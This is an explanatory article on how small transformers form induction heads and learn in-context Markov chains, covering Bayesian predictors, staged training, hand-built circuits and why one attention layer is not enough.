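# Solvable models of induction-head formation and in-context Markov-chain learning

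## Induction heads, Markov-chain tasks and solvable models

An induction head is a small circuit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next again. For example, if a story has already used the surname Dursley, which the model reads as several tokens, an induction head helps complete the name when its first token appears again.

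In 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues coined the term "induction head" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They analyzed transformers with at most two layers and found induction heads only in those with two attention layers. In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that language models acquire these heads during a short phase change in training, when their use of context improves sharply. It is hard to work out why the heads form, and why they form so suddenly, by studying a large model trained on ordinary text. Much of the later research therefore uses very small transformers and artificial sequences whose statistics are known exactly.

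### Tokens, vectors and attention

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over positions and sequences, of the negative log probability the model assigned to the token that came next.

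The network first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding. In the small models that Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues study in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), the starting vector at position $t$ is the sum of an embedding for the token and another for the position, $x_t = w_E(z_t) + p_t$. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running sum at a position is called its residual stream. Elhage and colleagues think of it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and later layers read from it what earlier layers wrote. One vector can carry several pieces of information at once as long as they lie in different directions. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the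 sum of the exponentials.

Attention moves information from one position to another. An attention head has four weight matrices: $W_Q$ for queries, $W_K$ for keys, $W_V$ for values and $W_O$ for outputs. The position that collects information supplies a query, and each position that might provide some supplies a key and a value. In a layer with a single head,

$$A_{ts} = \frac{\exp\left((W_K x_s)^\top (W_Q x_t)\right)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp\left((W_K x_r)^\top (W_Q x_t)\right)}, \qquad x_t \;\leftarrow\; x_t + W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_V x_s .$$

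The number $A_{ts}$ is the attention that position $t$ pays to position $s$. These numbers are positive and add up to one, so the head outputs a weighted average of the values. The sums stop at $t$ because the attention is causal. If the model could see the next token, it would not need to predict it. Many implementations also divide the score inside the exponential by the square root of the vector dimension, which only changes the score's scale.

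A head's queries and keys determine where it takes information from, and its values and outputs determine what it moves. Elhage and colleagues emphasized this separation because it lets one study the two halves of a head independently. When the matrices start out random and the vectors are long, all the scores are close to zero, so an untrained head pays nearly equal attention to all earlier positions and returns roughly an average of the context. To become useful, it has to concentrate its attention on fewer positions. Full transformers also contain feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Many of the small models omit these layers and are called "attention-only".

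### How an induction head works

Take a sequence that contains the tokens a, b somewhere and ends in a second a. The prediction should be b.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends one position back, using positional information alone. When b follows a, the head copies a into the residual stream at b's position. The copy must stay separate from b's own content. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, describes it as written to a buffer, a set of directions orthogonal to those that hold the token's own content. The vector at that position then encodes both b and the fact that a came before it.

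The induction head in the second layer does the search. At the final a, it forms a query from the current token and compares it with keys formed from the buffers. The query matches the key at b's position because b's buffer contains a. The head then copies b's own content to the end of the sequence, where the unembedding matrix turns it into a high probability for b.

Elhage and colleagues call the shifted key the central trick. Without the first layer, the vector at b's position holds only b and a position number, so it cannot match a query for a. Their one-layer models instead use what they call skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token A and the present token B together raise the probability of a third token C. For example, such a model can raise the probability of "mind" after "keep" and then "in". Skip-trigrams work only for combinations already stored in the weights.

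They also gave their two-layer model a severe test, a string of tokens picked at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Knowledge of which English words tend to go together is no help on such a string. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. I take this as good evidence about what the heads compute, and

 it says little about how they came to exist, since the method reads the weights of a model whose training is over.

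Real contexts often contain several earlier occurrences of *a*, each with its own successor. If the keys match equally well, the softmax splits the attention equally among the successors, and the head outputs their average, which gives the frequency with which each token has followed *a* in the context. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) called this version the statistical induction head.

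Copying from context in this way is a form of in-context learning, which *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) contrasts with in-weights learning. In-context learning uses information in the input sequence without changing any weights, while in-weights learning uses associations that gradient updates stored during training. A model relies on its weights when it predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the pair was common in its training text, and on its context when it completes an invented name because the name appeared three lines earlier. Training also produces the circuit that copies the invented name, but the association between the two halves of the name comes from the context.

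### What makes a model solvable

Physicists learned a great deal from the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which are simple enough to solve exactly. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that neural networks have similarly simple settings where one can calculate how learning proceeds, including some models of attention.

Models of induction heads can be solvable in several senses. In the weakest sense, one can write down only the best possible predictor for a task, which gives an exact standard for judging a trained network. For a simpler network, one may also be able to derive a formula for the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight. In the strongest sense, one can follow the weights from initialisation to the finished circuit. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *On the Emergence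 of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They proved that training on a minimal task keeps a modified two-layer transformer inside a 19-dimensional subspace of its parameter space, and they observed in experiments that only three of those dimensions account for the induction head.

These models are simpler than ordinary transformers. Bietti and colleagues freeze the embeddings and several other matrices at random values. Edelman and colleagues' minimal model drops the softmax and keeps one matrix and one list of positional weights. A result about such a network is exact for that network, but experiments still have to show whether an ordinary transformer learns in the same way. Simon and colleagues concede that each current nonlinear model captures only part of the dynamics and that no common framework connects them.

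### The in-context Markov-chain task

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one. A chain with $k$ states has a $k \times k$ transition matrix $P$, whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. Each row sums to one.

Edelman and colleagues build their task from Markov chains. For each training sequence, they draw a new transition matrix, sampling each row independently from a Dirichlet distribution. They draw the first state from the chain's stationary distribution, its long-run state frequencies, and each later state from the matrix row for the current state. The states, usually two or three, are the tokens, and the network must predict each next token without seeing the matrix.

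No transition matrix recurs across training sequences, so memorising one is useless. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) makes the general point that when every sequence has fresh parameters, a model can learn from training only what the sequences share. They share the family of sources and the prior distribution over their parameters. The Bayesian predictor that uses both uniquely minimises the training loss, and one can compute it before training.

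The computation is short when the rows are independent and Dirichlet-distributed. The Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of probabilities $(p_1, \dots, p_k)$, with density proportional to $\prod_j p_j^{\alpha_j - 1}$. If every $\alpha_j$ equals 1, the density is constant, so the prior on each row is uniform.

Suppose the current state is $i$. Let $c_{ij}$ count the moves from $i$ to $j$ so far, and let $N_i = \sum_j c_{ij}$. A row $(p_1, \dots, p_k)$ gives those moves the probability $\prod_j p_j^{c_{ij}}$. Moves out of other states depend on other rows, and since the rows are independent they carry no information about this one. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives a posterior density proportional to

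$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} p_j^{\,c_{ij} + \alpha_j - 1},$$

which is again a Dirichlet distribution, now with parameters $c_{ij} + \alpha_j$. The mean of a Dirichlet distribution is each parameter divided by their sum, so

$$\mathbb{E}[P_{ij} \mid \text{context}] = \frac{c_{ij} + \alpha_j}{N_i + \sum_m \alpha_m} = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k} \quad \text{for the uniform prior.}$$

The posterior mean is the best prediction under cross-entropy loss. If the network outputs probabilities $f_j$, its expected loss given the context is $-\sum_j \mathbb{E}[P_{ij} \mid \text{context}] \log f_j$, which is smallest when each $f_j$ equals the corresponding posterior mean. Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, use the same argument and identify the result as Laplace smoothing, a rule Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. It adds one imaginary observation,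 called a pseudo-count, to the count of each possible move.

One can also write the estimate as a compromise:

$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k} = \frac{N_i}{N_i + k} \cdot \frac{c_{ij}}{N_i} + \frac{k}{N_i + k} \cdot \frac{1}{k} .$$

With few observations it stays near $1/k$. As the count $N_i$ grows, the observed frequencies take over.

Edelman and colleagues draw the first token from the stationary distribution, which depends on the whole matrix, so that token carries a little information that the formula ignores. They note that the difference becomes negligible in long contexts. The formula also assumes that the matrix's rows are independent. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) also study chains in which each conditional distribution shares a parent distribution with others. Observations in one context then affect predictions in another, and the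 best predictor no longer has a simple closed form.

### Three predictors on seven tokens

Networks do not learn the best rule immediately, so it is useful to compare them with simpler rules during training. The uniform predictor ignores the context. The unigram predictor uses the frequency of each token in the context and ignores their order. The bigram predictor uses how often each token followed the current one, with or without smoothing.

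Suppose a three-state chain produces the context 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1. Token 1 occurs four times, token 2 twice and token 3 once, which gives the unigram frequencies. The bigram rule counts only the tokens that follow a 1, because the context ends in 1. The first two 1s are followed by a 2, the third is followed by a 3, and the last has no successor yet. The counts for tokens 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 0, 2 and 1, with $N_1 = 3$.

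| Predictor | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 | Expected loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| Unigram | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 1.97 |
| Bigram, raw frequencies | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | infinite |
| Bigram, smoothed | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1.46 |

The last column uses the smoothed estimates as the next-token probabilities. Apart from a small correction for the first token, these are the correct probabilities given only the prior and this context. In this example, the unigram rule does worse than the uniform rule because it favors another 1, although no 1 has yet followed a 1. Averaged over many chains, it beats the uniform rule because some states are more common than others. This advantage shrinks as the number of states grows, because the stationary distribution of a random chain approaches the uniform one.

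A statistical induction head with perfectly sharp attention would attend equally to the second, fourth and sixth tokens, which each follow a 1, and return the raw frequencies 0, 2/3 and 1/3. Because of the zero, the loss would be infinite if the next token were also 1. D'Angelo and colleagues show that a special token at the start of the sequence can supply pseudo-counts to prevent this. The token adds the same constant to the softmax denominator whatever the context contains, and the model spreads that constant evenly over the vocabulary. The token's share of the attention therefore shrinks as matching tokens accumulate, just as the influence of pseudo-counts should.

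The prior determines the size of the pseudo-counts, and the network has to learn that prior across sequences. Feder and Urbanke measured this kind of learning with coin tosses instead of Markov chains. They trained one small transformer on coins that landed heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1. On new coins of the first kind, the first model's total log loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The corresponding Bayesian predictors differ by 2.290 bits.

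### The trigger task and the item-label task

Bietti and colleagues designed the trigger task to require both kinds of learning. Their text comes from a fixed bigram model estimated from a small Shakespeare corpus with a vocabulary of 65 characters. In each sequence, however, a few characters act as triggers, and each trigger is always followed by a single output character drawn afresh for that sequence. For example, "t" might always be followed by "s" in one sequence and by "q" in the next. A model can't predict the output at the trigger's first appearance, but an induction head can predict it every time after that. The triggers may stay fixed throughout training or change between sequences. The task is harder when they change, because the model must also work out whether a repeated character is a trigger.

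The item-label task looks more like classification. Chan and colleagues showed a 12-layer transformer eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label it had to predict. Reddy replaced the images with random vectors clustered around class centres, and the transformer with a two-layer attention network followed by a classifier. Each class keeps the same label throughout training, so a model can memorise the labels or find a matching item in the context and copy its label. Burstiness, the tendency of the same class to occur several times in one sequence, determines how often the context contains a matching item.

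Ordinary accuracy doesn't show whether a model is using in-context or in-weights learning, so both studies use special test sequences. To measure in-context learning, they present classes the model has never seen, with randomly assigned labels. Reddy also gives familiar classes the wrong labels in the context and checks whether the model predicts those labels. To measure in-weights learning, both studies test the model on a familiar class that is absent, or almost always absent, from the context.

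The tasks differ in what the weights must store. For Markov chains with independent rows, the weights need a counting procedure and the prior, and storing individual transitions doesn't help. In the trigger task, they must also store the fixed bigram statistics, a table of 65 by 65 probabilities. If the triggers are fixed, the weights can also store which characters they are. A model can solve the item-label task with either a complete table of classes and labels or, if the query's class appears in the context, an induction head. Adding classes makes the table harder to learn but doesn't change the induction head's copying procedure, so experimenters can vary the number of classes to influence which solution the model learns.

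## What small transformers do when trained on Markov chains

Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on the in-context Markov-chain task, mostly with two or three states. The residual stream had only 16 numbers per position, and every training sequence was 100 tokens long. They used AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size of each weight, with a learning rate of 0.00003 and 64 sequences per update. The published measurements use only the output at the last position, where the context is longest.

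The loss dropped quickly at the start, barely improved for a long stretch, and then dropped quickly again, almost to the level of the best possible predictor. Edelman and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the training data. All ten networks went through the same stages, although the drops came at different times.

### Identifying the rule behind a prediction

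On the plateau, the network's loss was close to that of the unigram predictor. This is suggestive, but two predictors can have the same loss and still make different predictions. For example, one could blend the uniform predictor with the bigram predictor in just the right proportions to match the unigram predictor's loss, and the blend would have nothing to do with the frequencies of single tokens. Edelman and colleagues therefore compared the predictions themselves, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a reference distribution $q$ and a network's output $p$, it is

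$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_j q_j \log \frac{q_j}{p_j} .$$

The divergence is the extra loss from predicting $p$ when the true probabilities are $q$, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree. For the context 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1 from the previous section, a network that returned the token frequencies 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 would have a divergence of zero from the unigram predictor and 0.51 bits from the smoothed bigram predictor.

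Edelman and colleagues tracked how far the network's output diverged from the uniform, unigram and bigram predictors throughout training. At first the output was closest to the uniform predictor. During the first drop in loss, its divergence from both the unigram and bigram predictors fell, but the unigram divergence fell much further and remained smaller along the plateau. During the second drop, the bigram divergence fell again while the unigram divergence rose. The network was therefore switching from the unigram rule to the bigram rule, which could not have been established from the loss curve alone.

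The same order appeared with more than three states, but only in longer sequences. With 100 tokens, there was still a plateau before the final drop, but the unigram and bigram predictors were too similar for a separate unigram stage to be visible. The unigram stage was visible with 200 tokens. This makes sense because a chain with more states has many more transition probabilities to estimate, and a short context contains few observations of each.

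### Attention maps

At the start of training, both layers spread their attention evenly over the context. By the end, the first layer acted as a previous-token head and the second as a statistical induction head.

An even average over the context contains the frequency of every token, so a network can reach the unigram predictor without sharpening its attention, as long as the output weights learn to turn that average into probabilities. Reaching the bigram predictor requires sharp attention in both layers.

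Edelman and colleagues warn against using attention maps to infer the order in which the two layers learn. The second layer's keys depend on the first layer's output, so a second-layer head whose weights are close to their final values can still produce a very different map from the one it produces at the end of training.

Shortly before the second drop, the maps also showed the first layer starting to favor positions an odd number of steps back, such as one, three and five, although only the position one step back is useful for this task. In a comparison with two states, this alternating pattern was visible after 64,000 training sequences, or 1,000 updates. Edelman and colleagues had found the same pattern in a gradient calculation for their minimal model, so seeing it in the transformer is some evidence that the two learn in related ways.

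### Networks with one layer

If the second drop comes from a two-layer circuit, a one-layer network should never show it. Edelman and colleagues trained one-layer transformers for eight times as long and saw no notable improvement beyond the unigram predictor. This held with or without feed-forward layers, and with either absolute or relative position encodings.

Bietti and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the trigger task, using transformers with one attention head per layer. They measured accuracy on the output characters from each trigger's second appearance onward. Two-layer models scored over 99% when the triggers stayed fixed throughout training and 95% when they changed between sequences. One-layer models scored around 55%.

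A uniform guess among 65 characters would be right less than 2% of the time, so the one-layer network was clearly using the context. It may have relied on frequency, since a character that follows every occurrence of a trigger will be unusually common in that sequence. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because a single attention layer has difficulty relating the current trigger, its earlier occurrence and the character that followed it.

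The attention maps of the two-layer network also depended on the kind of trigger. With fixed triggers, the induction head was active only for the characters that had served as triggers in training, so the attention weights had stored the triggers' identities. With changing triggers, the head was active for every repeated character. The network then often relied on the character it retrieved when that character was an unlikely successor under the fixed bigram statistics, which is sensible because an unlikely successor is a sign that the character before it is a trigger.

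### Trigrams

In a trigram chain, the next token depends on the previous two. Edelman and colleagues trained transformers with three heads in each layer on such chains, with 200 tokens of context. The networks went through four stages, in which their output was closest to the uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram predictors in turn. The loss had a long plateau in each stage, dropped suddenly between stages, and ended near the best possible value.

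Networks with a single head per layer never did better than the bigram predictor. Edelman and colleagues left the explanation for later work. A natural explanation is that, to match the last two tokens, each position needs a record of both tokens before it and their order, but a single head returns one weighted average that mixes them together.

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, repeated the trigram experiment with five symbols and examined the heads on each plateau. Their main network was a simplified disentangled transformer with two heads in the first layer and one in the second. This architecture appends each head's output to the representation instead of adding it, which keeps the outputs of different heads separate. They trained the network on sequences of 32 tokens for 16,384 updates.

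Both first-layer heads began by attending evenly to all earlier tokens. On the bigram plateau, both attended one position back. Then one head shifted its attention to two positions back, and the loss dropped to its final level. Varre and colleagues saw the same sequence in an ordinary attention-only transformer with three symbols, whether its embeddings were fixed or learned.

For these chains, the token two positions back is on average as informative as the token one position back. The heads could in principle have learned to attend to either position first, but across several seeds they more often started with one position back. Varre and colleagues conjecture that matching the current token is easier to learn. That token is always available at the final position, so the network only has to copy a token into the keys. Matching the token before it also requires a copy into the query.

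### Skipped stages

Some of these experiments show that a network does not have to master each simpler predictor before it can learn the next.

When Varre and colleagues added feed-forward layers, the bigram plateau disappeared. The network stayed at the unigram level for a while, and then a single head learned to attend to the previous two positions. Presumably the feed-forward layer can separate the two tokens that the head has mixed. The result about single-head networks came from attention-only models and does not extend to networks with feed-forward layers.

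The unigram plateau can disappear too. Edelman and colleagues' minimal model, which has no softmax, spent little or no time near the unigram predictor before reaching the bigram predictor, although its weights can express both. Something about the full transformer must therefore contribute to the plateau. In a separate experiment, they changed the training data so that token frequencies no longer helped prediction, and the transformers learned the bigram predictor faster. Training curves look much the same whether an early stage is a step towards the next one, a by-product, or an obstacle.

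The curves also do not explain why a plateau lasts as long as it does. Varre and colleagues measured the size of the gradient during training and found that it stayed small on the plateaus and spiked during the jumps. They also proved that, when sequences are very long, the gradient is almost zero at certain weight settings that implement the lower-order predictors. This explains why progress is slow near such a setting, but working out how many updates the network needs to leave it requires analysing the training dynamics.

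### Ten states and a standard architecture

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on chains with ten states rather than two or three, using contexts of 256 tokens. Like most transformers, theirs had feed-forward networks, one after each attention layer. They drew the training chains from a finite set, but when the set was large the network behaved much as it does when trained on fresh chains. It stayed near the unigram predictor for a long time, then moved abruptly to the bigram predictor.

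They measured attention patterns numerically instead of inspecting attention maps by eye. They measured how much the first layer attends to the preceding token and how much the second layer attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. They also used the entropy of each layer's attention weights to compute how many positions the layer effectively attends to.

During the unigram stage, the first layer attended to many positions and gave little extra weight to the preceding token. As the bigram stage began, that extra weight rose sharply and the layer attended to far fewer positions. The second layer also became more selective, concentrating on the tokens an induction head should retrieve. These changes occurred at the same time as the change in predictions.

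Gibson and colleagues then tested which connections the network used. They replaced the vector passing along each connection between blocks, one at a time, with its average over a batch of sequences, and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs. Replacing the vector on a connection that matters changes the predictions. With minor adjustments, networks restricted to the important connections kept much of their performance. This test gives better evidence than an attention map, which may show a pattern that the rest of the network doesn't use.

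In the unigram circuit, the first attention layer averages almost evenly over the sequence, and the feed-forward network after it converts the average into a prediction. The current token plays essentially no role. The bigram circuit uses the familiar pair of attention heads, but most of the information that the second layer compares and copies passes through the first feed-forward network, a step that an induction head doesn't need. The more standard network therefore has the same attention patterns as the small attention-only models, but passes information between its layers differently.

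### N-gram heads in deeper networks

Edelman and colleagues' networks match one previous token or, in the trigram task, two. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues trained deeper networks on a harder task in *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) and found heads that match two tokens. They called these n-gram heads, after the term for a run of $n$ tokens.

The sequences came from randomly generated probabilistic automata, which move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. Each automaton had 4 to 12 states before simplification, 4 to 18 symbols, and one to four possible moves from each state. A training example consisted of 10 to 20 strings from a single automaton, about 380 symbols in total, and the test automata were new. The right prediction depends on the hidden state, which the last one or two symbols may not determine, so n-gram counts only approximate the best predictor.

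Akyürek and colleagues examined a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token, and together they gave each position information about the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the latest two-token sequence. If the input ended in "nh", for instance, it attended to the tokens that had followed "nh" earlier. Successive layers can therefore perform some of the computation that Edelman and colleagues' trigram networks performed with several heads in the same layer.

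The layer 5 head appeared to match strings of symbols. If the network had worked out the automaton's structure, one would expect the head to favor tokens that the automaton had generated from the same hidden state, but it did not seem to. An attention pattern suitable for counting does not prove that the network counts, so Akyürek and colleagues looked for further evidence.

In one study, small auxiliary networks called probes were trained to read n-gram statistics from the models' hidden vectors. The probes recovered the relative frequencies of two- and three-token sequences more easily from transformers than from the other architectures tested, which included recurrent and convolutional networks. The advantage disappeared for raw counts. This fits how attention works, since softmax weights add up to one and so naturally produce proportions. But a successful probe shows only that the vectors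 contain the information, and the network may not use it.

Finally, Akyürek and colleagues compared predictions using the total variation distance, averaged over the first 100 symbols of the test sequences. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

| Transformer | Compared with | Average distance |
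|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | bigram model | 0.20 |
| 2 layers | trigram model | 0.25 |
| 12 layers | trigram model | 0.21 |
| 12 layers | true next-symbol probabilities | 0.36 |
| 12 layers | learned combination of n-gram frequencies | 0.16 |

The two-layer network was closer to the bigram model, while the 12-layer network was much closer to the trigram model than to the truth. No single-layer architecture performed better than trivially. I would put the most weight on the gap between 0.21 and 0.36. On the Markov-chain tasks, counting is also the correct method, so a network that predicts well will resemble a counting rule however it works inside. Here the network resembled a counting rule even where that rule was wrong.

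### Counting with smoothing

The closest match in the table was a small neural network that learned to combine the unigram, bigram and trigram frequencies it was given. This suggests that the large transformer was doing something similar rather than relying on trigram counts alone.

Edelman and colleagues' main experiment could hardly have detected the difference between smoothed and raw frequencies. In a two-state chain, the current state has typically occurred about fifty times by the end of a 100-token sequence. With fifty observed transitions, the pseudo-counts change each estimated probability by less than two percentage points.

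By contrast, the trigram task of Varre and colleagues provides few examples of each pair of symbols. Five symbols make 25 possible pairs, and a sequence of 32 tokens contains only 30 transitions from a pair to its successor, an average of 1.2 per pair. A rule that relied on exact matches would often have one example or none. Varre and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear which estimator transformers learn from sequences of limited length, even at the end of training.

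D'Angelo and colleagues studied this question using chains in which the next token depends on the last $k$ tokens. They showed that an induction head whose attention is not perfectly sharp also gives some weight to partial matches, and that each additional matching token multiplies the weight by some factor. If that factor is 20 and $k$ is 2, a position where both preceding tokens match gets 20 times the weight of one where a single token matches, and 400 times the weight of one where neither does. Exact matches therefore dominate the prediction when they are plentiful, but the prediction depends mostly on partial matches when there are no exact ones.

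This gives a more continuous picture of the stages. If both factors equal one, every position has the same weight and the output is the unigram frequencies. A large factor for only the most recent token gives the bigram predictor, large factors for both tokens give the trigram predictor, and intermediate values give mixtures of these predictors.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained networks, including fully standard transformers, and found the predicted attention patterns. Networks without a special token at the start of the sequence relied on partial matches. Networks with that token used pseudo-counts and matched the best possible predictor when the transition probabilities were drawn independently. When the probabilities for longer contexts resembled those for shorter ones, so that a partial match was informative, they combined both methods.

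## What one and two attention layers can compute

The two-layer networks in the previous section formed a previous-token head and a statistical induction head, while the one-layer networks never progressed beyond the unigram predictor. Training results alone don't show whether the one-layer networks were unable to express the bigram predictor or merely failed to learn it. To find out what an architecture can express, theorists choose the weights by hand instead of training them. If some choice of weights implements a rule, the architecture can express that rule, but proving that no choice does takes a different kind of argument.

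### A two-layer network with hand-chosen weights

Edelman and colleagues wrote down weights that make a two-layer attention-only transformer, with one head per layer, compute the bigram frequencies of its context. The vector at each position $t$ has three blocks of $S$ entries, where $S$ is the number of states. At the start, block 1 holds the one-hot vector $e_{z_t}$, which has a one in the entry for the token $z_t$ and zeros elsewhere. Blocks 2 and 3 are all zeros.

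Attention in this network can also depend on the distance between positions. When position $t$ attends to position $s$, its query is $W_Q x_t + r_{t-s}$, where the vector $r_{t-s}$ depends only on that distance. In the weights below, $I$ is the $S \times S$ identity matrix and $c$ is a large number.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query matrix $W_Q$ | $0$ | $c\,(I \;\; 0 \;\; 0)$ |
| Positional vector $r$ | all ones at distance 1, otherwise zero | zero |
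| Key matrix $W_K$ | $c\,(I \;\; 0 \;\; 0)$ | $(0 \;\; I \;\; 0)$ |
| Value and output matrices | copy block 1 into block 2 | copy block 1 into block 3 |

In layer 1, the dot product of the all-ones vector with any one-hot vector is 1. The score is therefore $c$ for the previous position, whatever its token, and zero for every other position. As $c$ grows, the attention concentrates on the previous position, and the vector at position $t$ approaches $(e_{z_t},\, e_{z_{t-1}},\, 0)$.

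In layer 2, the query reads block 1 and the key reads block 2. The score between the final position $T$ and position $s$ is $c$ if $z_{s-1} = z_T$ and zero otherwise, so

$$A_{Ts} = \frac{\exp\left(c\,\mathbf{1}\{z_{s-1} = z_T\}\right)}{\sum_{r} \exp\left(c\,\mathbf{1}\{z_{r-1} = z_T\}\right)} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\mathbf{1}\{z_{s-1} = z_T\}}{N_i} \quad \text{as } c \to \infty,$$

where $i = z_T$ is the current state and $N_i$ counts the earlier moves out of it. The head then averages the one-hot vectors of the tokens it attends to. Entry $j$ of block 3 becomes $c_{ij}/N_i$, the fraction of moves out of $i$ that went to $j$, and the final matrix $(0 \;\; 0 \;\; I)$ reads it out.

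The result is exact only as $c \to \infty$, but moderate values of $c$ come close. At position 100, layer 1 gives the previous token a share $e^c/(e^c + 99)$ of its attention, which is 60% for $c = 5$ and 99.6% for $c = 10$. A smaller $c$ is often enough in layer 2, because there are usually many correct positions to attend to. If half of the 100 positions match, $c = 5$ puts over 99% of the attention on them.

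The first position has no predecessor, so layer 1 can only copy that position's own token into block 2. On the context 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, this would create a false match and change the output from 0, 2/3, 1/3 to 1/4, 1/2, 1/4. D'Angelo and colleagues prevent this in their construction with a large negative positional score. Also, block 3 holds probabilities, but the softmax at the end of a standard transformer should receive their logarithms. Edelman and colleagues rescale the frequencies linearly as an approximation, and report that this can bring the loss close to the best possible. For example, tripling 0, 2/3 and 1/3 before the softmax gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24.

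The construction in *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) divides the work in the same way. Its first layer does not compare token content, and its second uses no positional information. Bietti and colleagues build the circuit from random vectors instead of one-hot ones, with weights that act as associative memories.

Edelman and colleagues' minimal model can also express both the bigram and the unigram rule with simple weights. If all the positional weight is at distance one and the matrix is the identity, the model outputs the bigram counts $c_{ij}$. If all the weight is at distance zero and the matrix is all ones, it outputs the count of each token, which is the unigram rule without normalization.

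### Why one layer is not enough

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that one layer must be exponentially larger than two to solve this task. The task is to output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Size here is the product $hmp$ of the number of heads $h$, the vector length $m$ and the number of bits $p$ in each number. Even with only three symbols, a one-layer network that always answers correctly needs a size at least proportional to the sequence length $n$. Two layers can do it with constant $h$ and $m$ and with $p$ proportional to $\log n$.

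The proof uses an argument from communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute something together. Alice has a string of $b$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_b$. Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $b$ and wants to know the bit $f_{i^*}$. Alice may send one message, without knowing Bob's number. If her message has fewer than $b$ bits, two different strings must lead to the same message. Bob will then give a wrong answer for one of them if $i^*$ is a position where they differ. Alice's message therefore needs at least $b$ bits.

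Sanford and colleagues show that a small one-layer network would let Alice get away with fewer. Alice and Bob jointly form the sequence

$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_b, f_b, ?$$

in which Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and every other $e_i$ to 0. With Alice's string 1, 0, 0, 1 and Bob's number 3, the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 0, ?, 0, 0, 1, ?. The last token is "?", its earlier occurrence is in Bob's third slot, and the token after that is $f_3 = 0$. A network that solves the task therefore outputs exactly the bit Bob wants.

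At the final position, the output of an attention head has the form

$$\frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B},$$

where $A$ is the weighted sum of the values at Alice's positions and $Z_A$ is the sum of their weights. $B$ and $Z_B$ are the same quantities for the remaining positions. In a one-layer network, the key and value at each position depend only on that position and its token. Alice can compute $A$ and $Z_A$ from her own bits, and Bob can compute the rest. She sends him the $m$ numbers in $A/Z_A$ and the single number $\log Z_A$, each rounded to a precision proportional to $p$. Repeating this for every head takes at most $C\,hmp$ bits for some constant $C$, and Bob can then finish the network's computation himself. Since no scheme works with fewer than $b$ bits, $hmp \ge b/C = (n-1)/(2C)$.

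This argument fails with a second layer. After a previous-token head has acted, the vector at each of Alice's positions also contains the token before it, which belongs to Bob, so Alice can no longer calculate her share alone.

The theorem holds for any query, key and value functions and any processing of the attention output, so a larger feed-forward layer doesn't help. It also extends to the statistical version of the task, because "?" appears only once earlier in the sequences used for the proof, so copying its successor and averaging over all successors give the same answer. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand, cites the result when explaining why its induction-head construction needs more than one layer.

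However, the bound is too weak to explain why one-layer networks trained on 100-token Markov chains stopped at the unigram predictor. For a network with one head, vectors of length 16 and 16-bit numbers, the message in the proof consists of 17 numbers of at least 48 bits each, more than 800 bits in total, while a sequence of 99 tokens contains only 49 of Alice's bits. The theorem also applies only to networks that are right on every sequence. A network could fail on the sequences in the proof and still do well on average, because in a long Markov chain with few states the current token has usually occurred many times.

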